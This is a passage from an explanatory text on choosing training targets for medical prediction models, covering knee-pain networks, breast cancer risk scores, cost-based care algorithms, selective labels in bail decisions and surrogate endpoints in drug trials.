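Hill and Schilling had a particular reason to worry about knees because they had predicted pain from this collection themselves. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (2023), Hill, Byrum and colleagues cropped each image to a square around the joint to keep site-specific markings from influencing the network. The network's predictions explained 14% of the variation in pain, close to the 16% in the 2021 study. They said their approach moved away from mimicking humans and toward creating knowledge. A year later, Hill said that for such discoveries "the burden of proof just goes way up".

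Some of the 2023 results look weaker in this light. The network scored 0.78 at recognizing extreme pain, not far above the 0.73 for beer. It was 96% accurate at deciding whether a pain score fell below 50, but only because few scores did. It found only 4 of the 472 knees with scores below 50. It identified more than half of the painful knees that radiologists had graded 0, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many painless grade 0 knees it also flagged.

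The beer study doesn't show that either pain network used a shortcut. In a passage quoted in Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the researchers say that a model's ability to learn a variable doesn't mean that it uses the variable for another task. Some of the 0.73 may also come from real anatomy, because men drink more beer than women and have larger knees.

The study does show that a modest success at prediction is weak evidence of a discovery, which matters especially for pain. The network's lead over the Kellgren-Lawrence grade in predicting pain was 6 percentage points, so a shortcut worth 2 points would make up a third of it. A shortcut of that size would hardly matter for the similar network that the 2021 team trained to copy the grade, because that network explained 87% of the variation in grades.

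### Which of the pain study's checks answer the objection

The 2021 team had anticipated much of this. Their best check was to train the network on four of the five sites and test it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. Because the test site was absent from the training data, the network couldn't rely on having learned which sites have patients in more pain. The new networks did better than the grade at every site. On average they explained 13% of the variation in pain, against 10% for the grade, and accounted for 31% of the racial gap, against 7%.

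So recognizing the site can't explain the main result, though it may have inflated it. Within single sites, the original network explained 14% of the variation on average instead of 16%. At an unfamiliar site, the lead over the grade was 3 percentage points, half the lead in the main analysis, probably in part because there were fewer patients to train on.

The team also controlled for the site, the visit at which the X-ray was taken, age, sex, weight relative to height, earlier knee injuries, smoking and drinking. The relationship between the network's score and pain weakened but remained strong, with a slope of 0.77 instead of 0.94. Weight was an obvious possible shortcut, since it is likely to show on an X-ray and heavier people have more knee pain, but the network still outperformed the grade within every weight group. These checks deal reasonably well with the shortcuts that the team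 thought of. They can't rule out a shortcut that nobody recorded, and in the Dartmouth researchers' experience, networks learn those too.

The map of influential regions is a weaker defense because a difference in brightness or sharpness between machines affects the whole image, including the space between the bones. *Mask of Truth*, a study of shortcuts in several kinds of medical image, found that in photographs of the eye, such a method can highlight the correct region even though the model is using the wrong feature.

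#### Could the network have recognized race?

Race is the hardest shortcut to exclude, and the most important one for a claim about a racial gap. The team pointed out that the network's score still predicted pain after they controlled for race, income and education, and that it predicted pain better than the grade did within each group. This proves that the network had learned more than the patient's race, but not that none of the 43% comes from information about race.

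Suppose Black and white patients had equally damaged knees on average, but Black patients reported 10 points more pain for reasons entirely outside the knee, and a network could judge the damage and recognize race from the shape of the bones. Its most accurate prediction would be the pain expected from the damage, plus 10 points if the patient is Black. It would predict pain well within each group because it measures damage. Controlling for its score would also reduce the racial gap to zero, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the whole gap came from inside the knee.

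The team got a better answer from another experiment, in which they removed every Black patient from the training data so that the network could not learn that Black patients report more pain. Its score still reduced the racial gap by about a fifth, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients reduced the gap by 4.9 times as much as the grade did, on average.

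The team takes the difference between 2.3 and 4.9 as evidence that diverse training data helps a network learn features that matter to Black patients. That may well be right, but a network that partly recognized race would produce the same difference. The lower figure is therefore safer. Even by that figure, the grade seems to miss something in the knee that is related to the racial gap, but it is unclear whether this explains two-fifths of the gap or closer to one-fifth.

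The MRI results are harder to interpret. For 22% of the observations, the team also had radiologists' scores of MRI scans, which show cartilage and other soft tissue that X-rays don't. In this group, the network's score accounted for 52% of the racial gap and the MRI scores for only 2%. The team presents this as a success for the network, but if the missing damage is in the knee, an MRI would probably reveal at least some of it. The MRI scores were a crude summary of ten yes-or-no variables, so they may have missed the damage, as the grade did. Training a network on the MRI scans themselves, with pain as the target, would be more informative.

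#### From a pain score to a decision about surgery

In a simulation, the team compared two rules for choosing candidates for knee replacement. Both required severe pain. The first also required a Kellgren-Lawrence grade of 3 or 4, while the second required an equally rare value of the network's score. Under the second rule, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%, and the share that had severe pain but did not qualify fell from 51% to 40%. For lower-income patients, the share that qualified rose from 10% to 13%.

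Part of this increase comes from the method, because a score trained to find painful knees will select more knees that also meet the pain requirement. The team calls the analysis speculative because they could not observe how surgeons decide or how the score would affect patients. The reduction in pain after surgery would be a more direct target for this decision, but only patients whom surgeons had already chosen would have that data.

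Pain scores are also noisy labels. Hill and colleagues note that for people of this age, a change of less than about 20 points on the questionnaire may be measurement error. Random errors average out over thousands of patients, so the team could still study a gap of 10.6 points between groups. But these errors limit how well any network can appear to perform, so the true relationship between knee damage and pain is probably stronger than the measured 16%.

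All of these knee results come from one cohort. The 2021 team says that other researchers need to validate the score in independent populations, and the beer and beans study makes that more urgent. The pain study is good evidence that the old grade leaves out something relevant to pain, but it isn't yet a good reason to use the new score to choose patients for surgery.

### Breast density and later cancer

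Mammograms allow a cleaner comparison, because overlapping groups of researchers used them to train models on both kinds of target. Radiologists grade *breast density*, the amount of glandular and fibrous tissue relative to fat, in four categories. Dense tissue is associated with a higher risk of cancer and can hide a tumor on the image. By 2022, clinics in 38 American states had to tell women if their breasts were dense, even though radiologists' assessments varied widely (Dontchos, Cavallo-Hom and colleagues, 2022, *Impact of a Deep Learning Model for Predicting Mammographic Breast Density*).

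Constance Lehman, a radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, and colleagues at MIT built a model to apply the four categories consistently. In *Mammographic Breast Density Assessment Using Deep Learning* (2019), they describe training it on 41,479 mammograms from 27,684 women, labeling each mammogram with the category the original radiologist had chosen. They then put the model into routine use at the hospital, where eight radiologists reviewed its assessments of 10,763 mammograms as dense or not dense and accepted 10,149 of them (94%).

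Lehman pointed out in RSNA's *Artificial Intelligence Used in Clinical Practice to Measure Breast Density* that the model was not necessarily wrong in the other 6%, since density is a subjective judgment. The 94% doesn't independently confirm the model either, because the radiologists had already seen its answer, just as the pathologists reviewing AIM-MASH had seen its scores. Neither number is of much use for predicting who will get cancer.

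Lehman also worked with the same MIT group on a model that predicts cancer itself. In a 2019 study led by Adam Yala, they trained a network on mammograms from the same hospital, each labeled by whether doctors diagnosed breast cancer within the next five years. On the ranking measure, the network scored 0.68 from the image alone and 0.70 when it also used information such as age and family history. The Tyrer-Cuzick model, an established formula that includes breast density among its risk factors, scored 0.62 on the same women.

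| | Density model | Cancer risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A radiologist's density category | Cancer diagnosis within five years |
| When the label is available | The same day | Up to five years later |
| Main result | Radiologists accepted 94% of its assessments | Ranked women by risk with a score of 0.68 from the image alone |
| What could show that it is wrong | Another reader's opinion | What happens to the woman |

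Even a perfect copy of the radiologists' categories would give no information about a woman's risk beyond what density gives, so the 94% is less impressive than it looks next to the 0.68. The second model had a much harder task, and did somewhat better at it than a formula that already used density.

Training on later disease also lets researchers check a model's predictions against the number of women who develop cancer, which they can't do for density categories. If a model assigns 1,000 women a five-year risk of 3%, about 30 of them should develop cancer. If 60 do, researchers can correct the model.

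Data on later disease also takes years to collect, and it can be ambiguous. A cancer that doctors find eight months after a mammogram may already have been visible on it, so a network that learns to spot small tumors radiologists overlooked would appear to predict future cancer. Spotting those tumors is valuable, but a woman with a tumor needs a biopsy now, while a woman at high risk may need more frequent scans. Testing a model only on cancers found two or more years after the mammogram would help distinguish prediction from detection.

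*AI-Based Risk Scores From Screening Mammograms Predict Cancer Risk* (Gotkine and Sohrabi, 2026) describes a study in which AI risk scores rose over the years in women who developed cancer and stayed stable in women who did not. The rise might reflect changes in the breast that make cancer more likely, or a cancer that was already growing. Either way, a series of mammograms seems to contain more information than one. NYU Langone Health's *AI-Assisted Imaging Tool for Breast Cancer Could Tailor Screening for Women* (2026) describes a model that predicts a woman's five-year risk from her past and recent annual 3D mammograms.

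### Cancer risk scores reach the clinic

Lehman later founded a company, Clairity, to sell a risk score based on the mammogram. The FDA authorized its software on May 30, 2025, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN240047*. Fierce Biotech's *FDA clears first AI tool for breast cancer risk prediction* describes it as the first AI tool the agency has authorized for predicting five-year breast cancer risk from a routine mammogram. No existing device category fit it, so the FDA created one for radiology software that predicts future breast cancer.

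The software gives a percentage risk for the next five years. AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction* explains that it analyzes the mammogram separately and that radiologists do not use it to interpret the image. The patient can then receive the result. Unlike a pathologist given a model's score, the radiologist doesn't have to decide whether to accept the percentage, because it doesn't replace any judgment the radiologist makes. Under its authorization, the software may not diagnose cancer, recommend care or serve as the only basis for a decision, according to a summary by Innolitics.

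A new device category makes it easier for competitors to follow, because later products can apply through a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. On November 24, 2026, DeepHealth announced 510(k) clearance for Mammo Risk, which estimates breast cancer risk over three, four and five years. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026) calls it the first cleared product of this kind for 3D mammograms, which more than 90% of American mammography facilities can now take.

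These authorizations allow doctors to use the scores but don't specify what to do when a score is high. Extra scans for high-risk women might find cancers earlier, but they would also produce more false alarms and might not prevent any deaths, even if the score ranks women's risk correctly. To learn whether the scans prevent deaths, researchers would have to compare women whose screening followed the score with women whose screening did not. From January 1, 2027, American clinics will have a temporary billing code for these assessments. The American Medical Association created it to track their use and support the collection of evidence, which insurers may later use when deciding whether to pay.

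## When recorded outcomes are worse targets than human judgments

The pain network and the cancer model both predicted what happened to patients better than the older scores did. Recorded outcomes aren't always the better training target, though, because people's decisions also shape those records. A patient's medical costs depend on how much care the patient received, and a court can record a missed hearing only if a judge released the defendant. A model can predict records like these very accurately and still be a poor guide to a decision.

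### Health costs as a measure of need

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so the systems use commercial software to find the patients who most need the help. This software usually predicts how much each patient's care will cost in the following year. This is reasonable because sicker patients cost more on average, insurers record costs precisely, and the programs are partly meant to save money.

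Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, its scores and later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the program and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The software did not use race.

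The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the cutoff for automatic enrollment, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anemia than white patients with the same score.

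Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but people can still lack transport or time off work, distrust doctors, or get less attention from them.

Cost can stand in for need only if equally sick people have the same expected cost, regardless of group. If one group's care costs less at every level of sickness, even a perfect prediction of cost will rank its members too low for need.

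To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. The middle columns show how much of each total across all patients this group accounts for.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
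|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions found almost as much avoidable cost as the model trained on total costs, and its top group had nearly twice the share of Black patients. A developer who compared only avoidable costs would have seen little reason to prefer either label.

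The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which replacing healthier white patients with sicker Black patients raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses during the year, which no model could know in advance, so the rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

Doctors did not correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and the difference could easily be chance (P = 0.83). The enrolled patients also had no more chronic conditions than randomly picked patients would have had. Other things affected enrollment, such as where a patient's doctor worked, so this isn't a clean test of the doctors' judgment. Still, the remedy here was to train on a better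 outcome, and there is no sign that training on the doctors' choices would have worked as well.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the label to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

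The new label has a milder version of the old one's flaw. A chronic condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it. The Black patients in the study were sicker than the white patients but had fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year versus 4.9), so the count probably misses some of their illness.

Later work looked for ways to catch or limit such errors. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method that compares how well a model can learn each candidate label for each group. The method identified the least biased of the three labels using data from only 1,024 patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) considers how adding inputs can make a model worse when its label is flawed. Developers should leave out an input if, given the other inputs, it predicts a higher value for the label but a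 lower one for the true outcome, or the reverse. For example, living far from a hospital might go with slightly worse health but lower costs, and a cost model given the distance would rank remote patients too low. But checking for this problem requires some data on the true outcome.

### Outcomes that a judge's decision hides

After an arrest in New York City, a judge may have to decide whether to jail or release the defendant until trial. The decision depends on how likely the defendant is to miss court if released. A developer could train a model on missed court dates, but nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have appeared in court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) calls this the *selective labels* problem, which arises when earlier human decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes.

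Suppose 200 defendants have identical records, with the same age, charge and criminal history. Half have relatives in the courtroom, whom the judge can see but the data do not mention.

| | Relatives present | No relatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Would miss court if released | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Released by the judge | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Released and missed court | 10 | 10 | 20 |

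A model trained on the released defendants predicts that people with this record miss court 20/120 = 17% of the time. If the judge released everyone, the rate would be 60/200 = 30%. For the 80 defendants in jail, the model predicts about 13 missed court dates, but the true number would be 40. A city that released them based on these predictions would get three times as many missed dates as it expected.

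The training data are safe only if released and jailed defendants with the same record are equally likely to miss court:

P(misses court | record, released) = P(misses court | record)

The judge in the example breaks this condition because the judge is good at the job. Adding more of this judge's cases would make the 17% estimate more precise but would not correct it. If judges never release people with a certain record, the data contain no outcomes for those people.

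The judges' own decisions don't have this gap, because every defendant gets one. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) therefore proposes filling in a missing outcome with the experts' decision when experts consistently agree about that kind of case. However, the labels will then include any mistakes the experts share.

### Using lenient judges to check a model

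In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a way to check a model without guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released. Some New York judges release many more defendants than others, though they see similar defendants because the city assigns cases to judges more or less at random within a given courtroom and shift.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 15 miss court. The researchers have the model choose the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, which leaves 80 free, as many as the stricter judge released. If six of those ten missed court, 12 of the remaining 80 did. That is three fewer than under the stricter judge, and the court recorded every outcome used in the comparison.

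The method can only test the effect of jailing more people. It can't show what would happen if a model released someone whom even the most lenient judges jailed. It also assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at spotting risks that aren't recorded in the data.

In this comparison, the model chose whom to jail better than the stricter judges did. Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a rule that ranks all defendants by predicted risk. It reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing court. The researchers also had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, which is false in the example with the relatives. The comparison with lenient judges is therefore better evidence that the model is useful,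 and the percentages are rough estimates of how useful it is.

The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions. Ranking defendants by its predictions gave better results than the judges' own decisions, just as Goldberg's formulas did better than most of his psychologists. Judges apparently reacted to things outside the records, and on balance those reactions added more error than insight. But the model trained on missed court dates did better still. So in the example that made selective labels famous, the flawed outcome was probably a better target than the judges' decisions, at least for predicting whether people come to court.

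### What else the judge was weighing

All of these comparisons count missed court dates, which the outcome model was trained to predict and the judges were not. A judge might think it worse to release someone who could hurt people than someone who might forget a hearing, and might hesitate to jail a parent who would lose a job. Two defendants can have the same 20% risk of missing court, but jail could do far more damage to one of them. Ranking people by predicted risk gives the best decisions only if people with the same risk are about equal in the other ways that matter. Otherwise the judge's decision reflects considerations that are missing from the recorded outcome.

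Kleinberg and colleagues tested two versions of this objection. Their rule reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could do so while also reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. That addresses the concern about those aims, but the same test can't be run for aims that nobody recorded, such as keeping a family together.

In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) used the same data to look for decisions that no private information could justify. They allowed judges to have some preferences of their own, such as leniency toward young defendants.

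Their method again relies on lenient judges. In the earlier example, the lenient judge's 90 released defendants missed court 18 times. If the other ten had also been released and all missed court, the total would be 28. The stricter judge saw similar defendants, and 15 of those released missed court, so at most 13 of the 20 jailed defendants, or 65%, would have missed court if released. Suppose the stricter judge also releases a group with worse records, and 70% of them miss court. The judge is then jailing a safer group and releasing a riskier one. If the two groups are alike in everything the judge cares about besides risk, the judge must be misjudging the risk.

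Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. At least 20% of them made systematic mistakes, treating low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. A statistical rule would have done at least as well as these judges under a range of views about how to weigh jail against missed court dates.

The test can't show that the other judges were right, because it assumes they had whatever private information would fit the data. It also depends on a list of what judges are allowed to care about. Rambachan and Ludwig tried risk alone, and risk combined with race, with race and age, and with race and the seriousness of the charge. A list with no limits could justify any decision. If judges were more lenient toward married defendants, and married defendants missed court more often, the test could classify a preference as an error.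 The cases date from 2008 to 2013, before New York changed its bail rules in 2019.

The objection is therefore partly right. Some judges do predict risk badly, and a model trained on their decisions would also fail to separate high risks from low ones. But a model trained on missed court dates reflects none of the judges' other aims, good or bad, so someone has to add the good ones separately.

### When the data already contain the doctor's suspicion

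A model trained on a correct, complete and important outcome can still mostly copy human judgment. Few labels are as reliable as a death in the hospital, but a model that predicts it from medical records is also given data on what the doctors did, and doctors act on their suspicions. A doctor's order for a troponin test, which detects damage to the heart, is itself evidence that the patient may be having a heart attack, whatever the result.

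*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from earlier research on white blood cell counts. Patients with an abnormal count were more likely to survive three years than patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual hour. Someone had been worried enough about the second group to order a blood test in the middle of the night, and that worry was more informative about survival than the test result.

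To test how much such signals can predict, they trained networks on hospital bills for 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The bills listed the tests, scans and drugs from the first calendar day of each stay, but no test results, vital signs or doctors' notes. The networks also received basic facts such as the patient's age and how the patient arrived. The table compares the networks with published models that used full medical records, on the ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5.

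| Outcome | Billing data | Full medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The billing models scored 78% to 89% as far above 0.5 as the published models, which used full records. The billing models were at a disadvantage because a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. contributed only half an hour of data, while the published models had a full 24 hours. The comparison isn't exact, because the published models came from two other hospitals.

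It also doesn't prove that the full-record models were relying on doctors' orders. An order and its result contain overlapping information, so a model could score similarly using either. Some charges also reflect an obvious emergency more than a doctor's hunch. But a high score alone can't show that a model has found anything the doctor missed.

Suppose a doctor suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test, which comes back normal. The doctor rules the condition out, but a model that has learned to associate the order with risk may still predict a high risk. The doctor might then order more tests to find out why. These tests would waste time and change the pattern of orders that the model depends on.

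A model helps a doctor with a patient only if it predicts outcomes better than the doctor's own actions do. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues therefore propose that developers show their model beats a baseline trained only on clinicians' actions before claiming it can guide decisions about individual patients. Developers should also show that the improvement comes from other data, such as raw images or continuous monitoring. This requirement seems sensible and quick to meet, since each billing model trained in under a day. A model that fails it can still help a hospital manager plan how many beds and nurses the wards will need, because that forecast is useful whether it reflects the patients' physiology or their doctors' suspicions.

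### Targets chosen because the data were there

Developers sometimes use a target they know is flawed. Kernahan and colleagues found this with tools built around whatever data the health records contained. They searched for papers published between January 2023 and June 2024 on tools that read the free text in medical records to support doctors' decisions. After screening, they had ten that described how developers built a model.

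For each paper, they used the clinical problem in its introduction to work out an ideal target, which specified what the tool should predict and who or what should supply the labels, such as a specialist, a general practitioner or a laboratory test. They then compared this ideal with the target the developers had used. Where the two differed, imprecise wording about what the model did could hide the difference, so a later team might build on the work without noticing.

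Ten papers are too few to show how common this is, and Kernahan and colleagues sometimes had to infer the ideal target themselves. But writing down the ideal target before looking at the data is useful. It would have distinguished "patients who need help" from "patients who will be expensive" before anyone trained a model.

### Deciding whether an outcome is fit to train on

A developer can check any outcome by finding out who recorded it, for whom it is missing, and what else the decision has to take into account. For example, the label in the MIT breast cancer model is a diagnosis within five years. A doctor recorded it, usually after a scan and a biopsy, so women who are screened more often have more chances to be diagnosed. If those women differ in ways that show on a mammogram, the model could learn who gets screened as well as who gets cancer.

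The label may also be missing for women who moved away or stopped coming. If the hospital counts them as healthy, their cancers are mislabeled in the training data. Leaving them out avoids those errors, but then the model learns only from women who stayed, as the bail model learned only from people whom judges released. A link to a cancer registry would recover many of the missing diagnoses, but no registry can supply the missing outcomes for jailed defendants, because they had no opportunity to miss a court date.

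A diagnosis also doesn't show how much a woman would gain from earlier detection. Some tumors grow so slowly that they would never have harmed her. A radiologist and a patient can discuss this possibility, but a model trained on diagnoses doesn't account for it. Its risk estimate can still inform that discussion, provided nobody treats it as the decision.

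## Surrogate endpoints and what a new measure must show

A model that scores women's risk of breast cancer can help a clinic decide which women to scan more often. A drug company might want to use the same score to test a drug, by giving it to women and checking whether their scores fall. This would take months, while counting cancers would take years. The score would then be a *surrogate endpoint*, a measure that a trial uses in place of the outcome that matters to patients. A score can rank women by risk very well and still be unsuitable as a surrogate endpoint.

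Trials use surrogates mainly to finish sooner and enroll fewer patients. Suppose that 5% of untreated patients develop a serious liver complication during a trial and that a drug halves this figure. The trial needs about 900 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the same drug improves a biopsy score in 30% of patients, compared with 10% on placebo, about 60 in each group are enough.

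### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat and increased deaths

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These patients are more likely than others to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

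The researchers stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch summarizes the final analysis of both drugs, after an average of ten months. The table also gives the causes of death.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from an irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
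| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. But they could suppress the extra beats in the patients enrolled, so a trial that measured only the beats would have counted as a success. Fainting, nonfatal heart attacks and nonfatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in the two groups, so measuring these milder problems would not have revealed the danger either.

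The researchers could not explain the extra deaths. Extra beats may be a sign of a damaged heart without causing death, or the drugs may have done a separate harm that outweighed the benefit of suppressing the beats. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should not give either drug to heart attack patients whose extra beats cause few or no symptoms.

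### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure is a surrogate for an outcome only if a test of whether the treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Prentice turned this into two conditions. With T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome, they are:

- **The surrogate predicts the outcome:** P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y).
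- **The surrogate captures the treatment's effect:** P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S). Among patients with the same surrogate value, those who had the treatment and those who did not have the same chance of the outcome.

Prentice states both conditions in terms of the rate at which patients die or fall ill at each moment, given their surrogate measurements up to then. He also adds a technical requirement that a treatment's effects on the surrogate must not exactly cancel out in their effect on average risk.

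It is fairly easy to find a surrogate that predicts the outcome, but much harder to find one that captures the treatment's effect, because the treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate. Tumor shrinkage fails this condition if a cancer drug shrinks tumors but also damages the heart. Among patients whose tumors shrank equally, those on the drug would die more often than those not on it.

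In Prentice's main example, researchers wanted to compare breast cancer screening programs by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting to count deaths. For this to work, women without such a diagnosis would need to have the same death rate whether or not they were screened, so "advanced" has to include nearly every dangerous cancer. Women with the diagnosis would also need to have the same death rate in both groups. Screening may change the mix of moderately and very dangerous cancers within a broad category, so "advanced" also has to be narrow, which tends to conflict with the first requirement.

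Whether a measure qualifies also depends on the treatment. Prentice suggests that blood pressure could be a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

Random error in the surrogate can break the capture condition even when the underlying biology satisfies it. Suppose that scarring alone determines a patient's risk and that a drug reduces scarring. A pathologist who often errs by a stage gives a treated and an untreated patient the same score of 3. The treated patient probably has less scarring, because treated patients have less on average, so treatment status still helps predict the outcome. A consistent system such as AIM-MASH has an advantage here because it removes much of that error. But consistency doesn't help if the drug affects patients in ways that the scale doesn't record.

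Checking the capture condition requires a trial that records both the surrogate and the outcome, so it involves the same long wait the surrogate was meant to avoid. Failing to find a difference in outcome between treated and untreated patients with the same score doesn't prove there is none, especially in a small trial. Molenberghs (2002) notes that the criteria are hard to verify and match Prentice's own definition only when the surrogate and the outcome each have two possible values.

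### The surrogate paradox

A measure can predict the outcome perfectly in every group of patients and still point the wrong way about a treatment. Suppose that higher values of S and Y are both better, that T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, and that

Y = S − 2T

Suppose also that treatment raises S by 1. The table shows what would happen to three patients with and without treatment.

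| Patient | S untreated | Y untreated | S treated | Y treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Within both the untreated and treated groups, a patient whose S is one point higher has a Y one point higher. But treatment raises the average S from 5 to 6 and lowers the average Y from 5 to 4. It adds 1 to Y through S and subtracts 2 directly. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. The capture condition rules it out, because an untreated patient with an S of 6 has a Y of 6, while a treated patient with the same S has a Y of 4.

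Mixing treated and untreated patients doesn't necessarily expose the problem. If S has a standard deviation of 5 among untreated patients and half of all patients receive the treatment at random, the correlation between S and Y in the combined data is (25 − 0.25) / (25 + 0.25) = 0.98. A developer who tested S on these patients would find that it predicts the outcome very well, and a company that used S to judge the treatment would approve of a harmful treatment.

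### Comparing effects across many trials

*Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) extended Prentice's approach by separately measuring the association between surrogate and outcome among patients given the same treatment, and the ratio of the treatment's effect on the outcome to its effect on the surrogate. In the example above, the association is perfect and the ratio is −1. The ratio from one trial can be used to predict the result of another only if it is roughly constant across trials, which a single trial can't show.

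*Trial-level validation* therefore compares many trials. For each one, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. They then fit a line:

effect on outcome = a + b × (effect on surrogate) + error

If the line explains most of the variation between trials (an R² near 1), the surrogate would have been a good guide to which treatments worked. R² can be low even when the surrogate perfectly predicts the outcome for individual patients. Suppose each point of S adds one point to Y, and three drugs raise S by 1, 2 and 3 points but also have direct effects on Y of −2, 0 and −4. Their total effects on Y are then −1, 2 and −1. S still predicts Y perfectly within every treatment group, but the correlation between the drugs' effects on S and their effects on Y is zero.

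The main practical obstacle is a shortage of trials. *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, by Molenberghs, Alonso Abad and colleagues, illustrates the method with five trials in schizophrenia. Even if five trials gave an R² of 0.80, an approximate 95% confidence interval would run from nearly 0 to 0.99. A line fitted to drugs that work in similar ways also may not hold for a new kind of drug, which is often the kind a company most wants to test.

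### What accuracy leaves open for a learned score

Most evidence for AI risk scores comes from comparing patients with one another. A cancer model's ranking score of 0.70 doesn't show whether a woman's risk falls when a drug lowers her risk score.

Training on outcomes doesn't solve this, because a network will use any feature that predicts the outcome, including one that merely accompanies the disease. Suppose a network predicts liver failure partly from tissue texture, and a drug changes the texture without slowing the disease. The score would improve even though the patients did not. A larger training set might make the network more accurate while also making it rely more on texture. Developers face a related problem when they train a chatbot to score higher on a reward model.

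The evidence that PathAI's continuous fibrosis score predicts cirrhosis came from trials of an unsuccessful drug. Those trials had little chance of showing that lowering the score with an effective drug prevents liver failure, and this has yet to be shown.

A score that fails as a surrogate can still help choose patients for a trial. A company could enroll people with high scores, who are more likely to fall ill, and then count how many do. The trial would need fewer patients, and its conclusion wouldn't depend on how the drug affects the score.

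### Old scores can be weak surrogates too

The measure that misled doctors in CAST was extra heartbeats, which they already trusted and no computer had to learn. An established liver score could mislead a trial in the same way. MASH trials usually accept two biopsy goals, one of which is to clear the disease without worsening the scarring. *MASH Fibrosis, Not Resolution, Predicts Mortality* (Joszt and Younossi, 2026) discusses data that, like the 2015 paper by Angulo and colleagues, suggest MASH itself does not predict death once researchers account for the stage of scarring. If so, clearing MASH may be a poor surrogate for longer survival.

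These data also concern prediction, so they can't settle the question. A drug that clears inflammation might prevent scarring that would have become dangerous many years later. And the strong link between scarring and death doesn't prove that a drug which reduces scarring by one stage will prolong life.

Zobair Younossi, a liver specialist at Georgetown University, wants trials to focus on scarring. In AJMC's *Fibrosis-Focused End Points Could Reshape MASH Trial Design* (2026), Younossi argues that AI-based analysis could detect small changes in scarring, making the trials' goal easier to achieve. That is an advantage only if the small changes matter to patients. Otherwise, a more sensitive measure will just help companies win approval for drugs with trivial effects.

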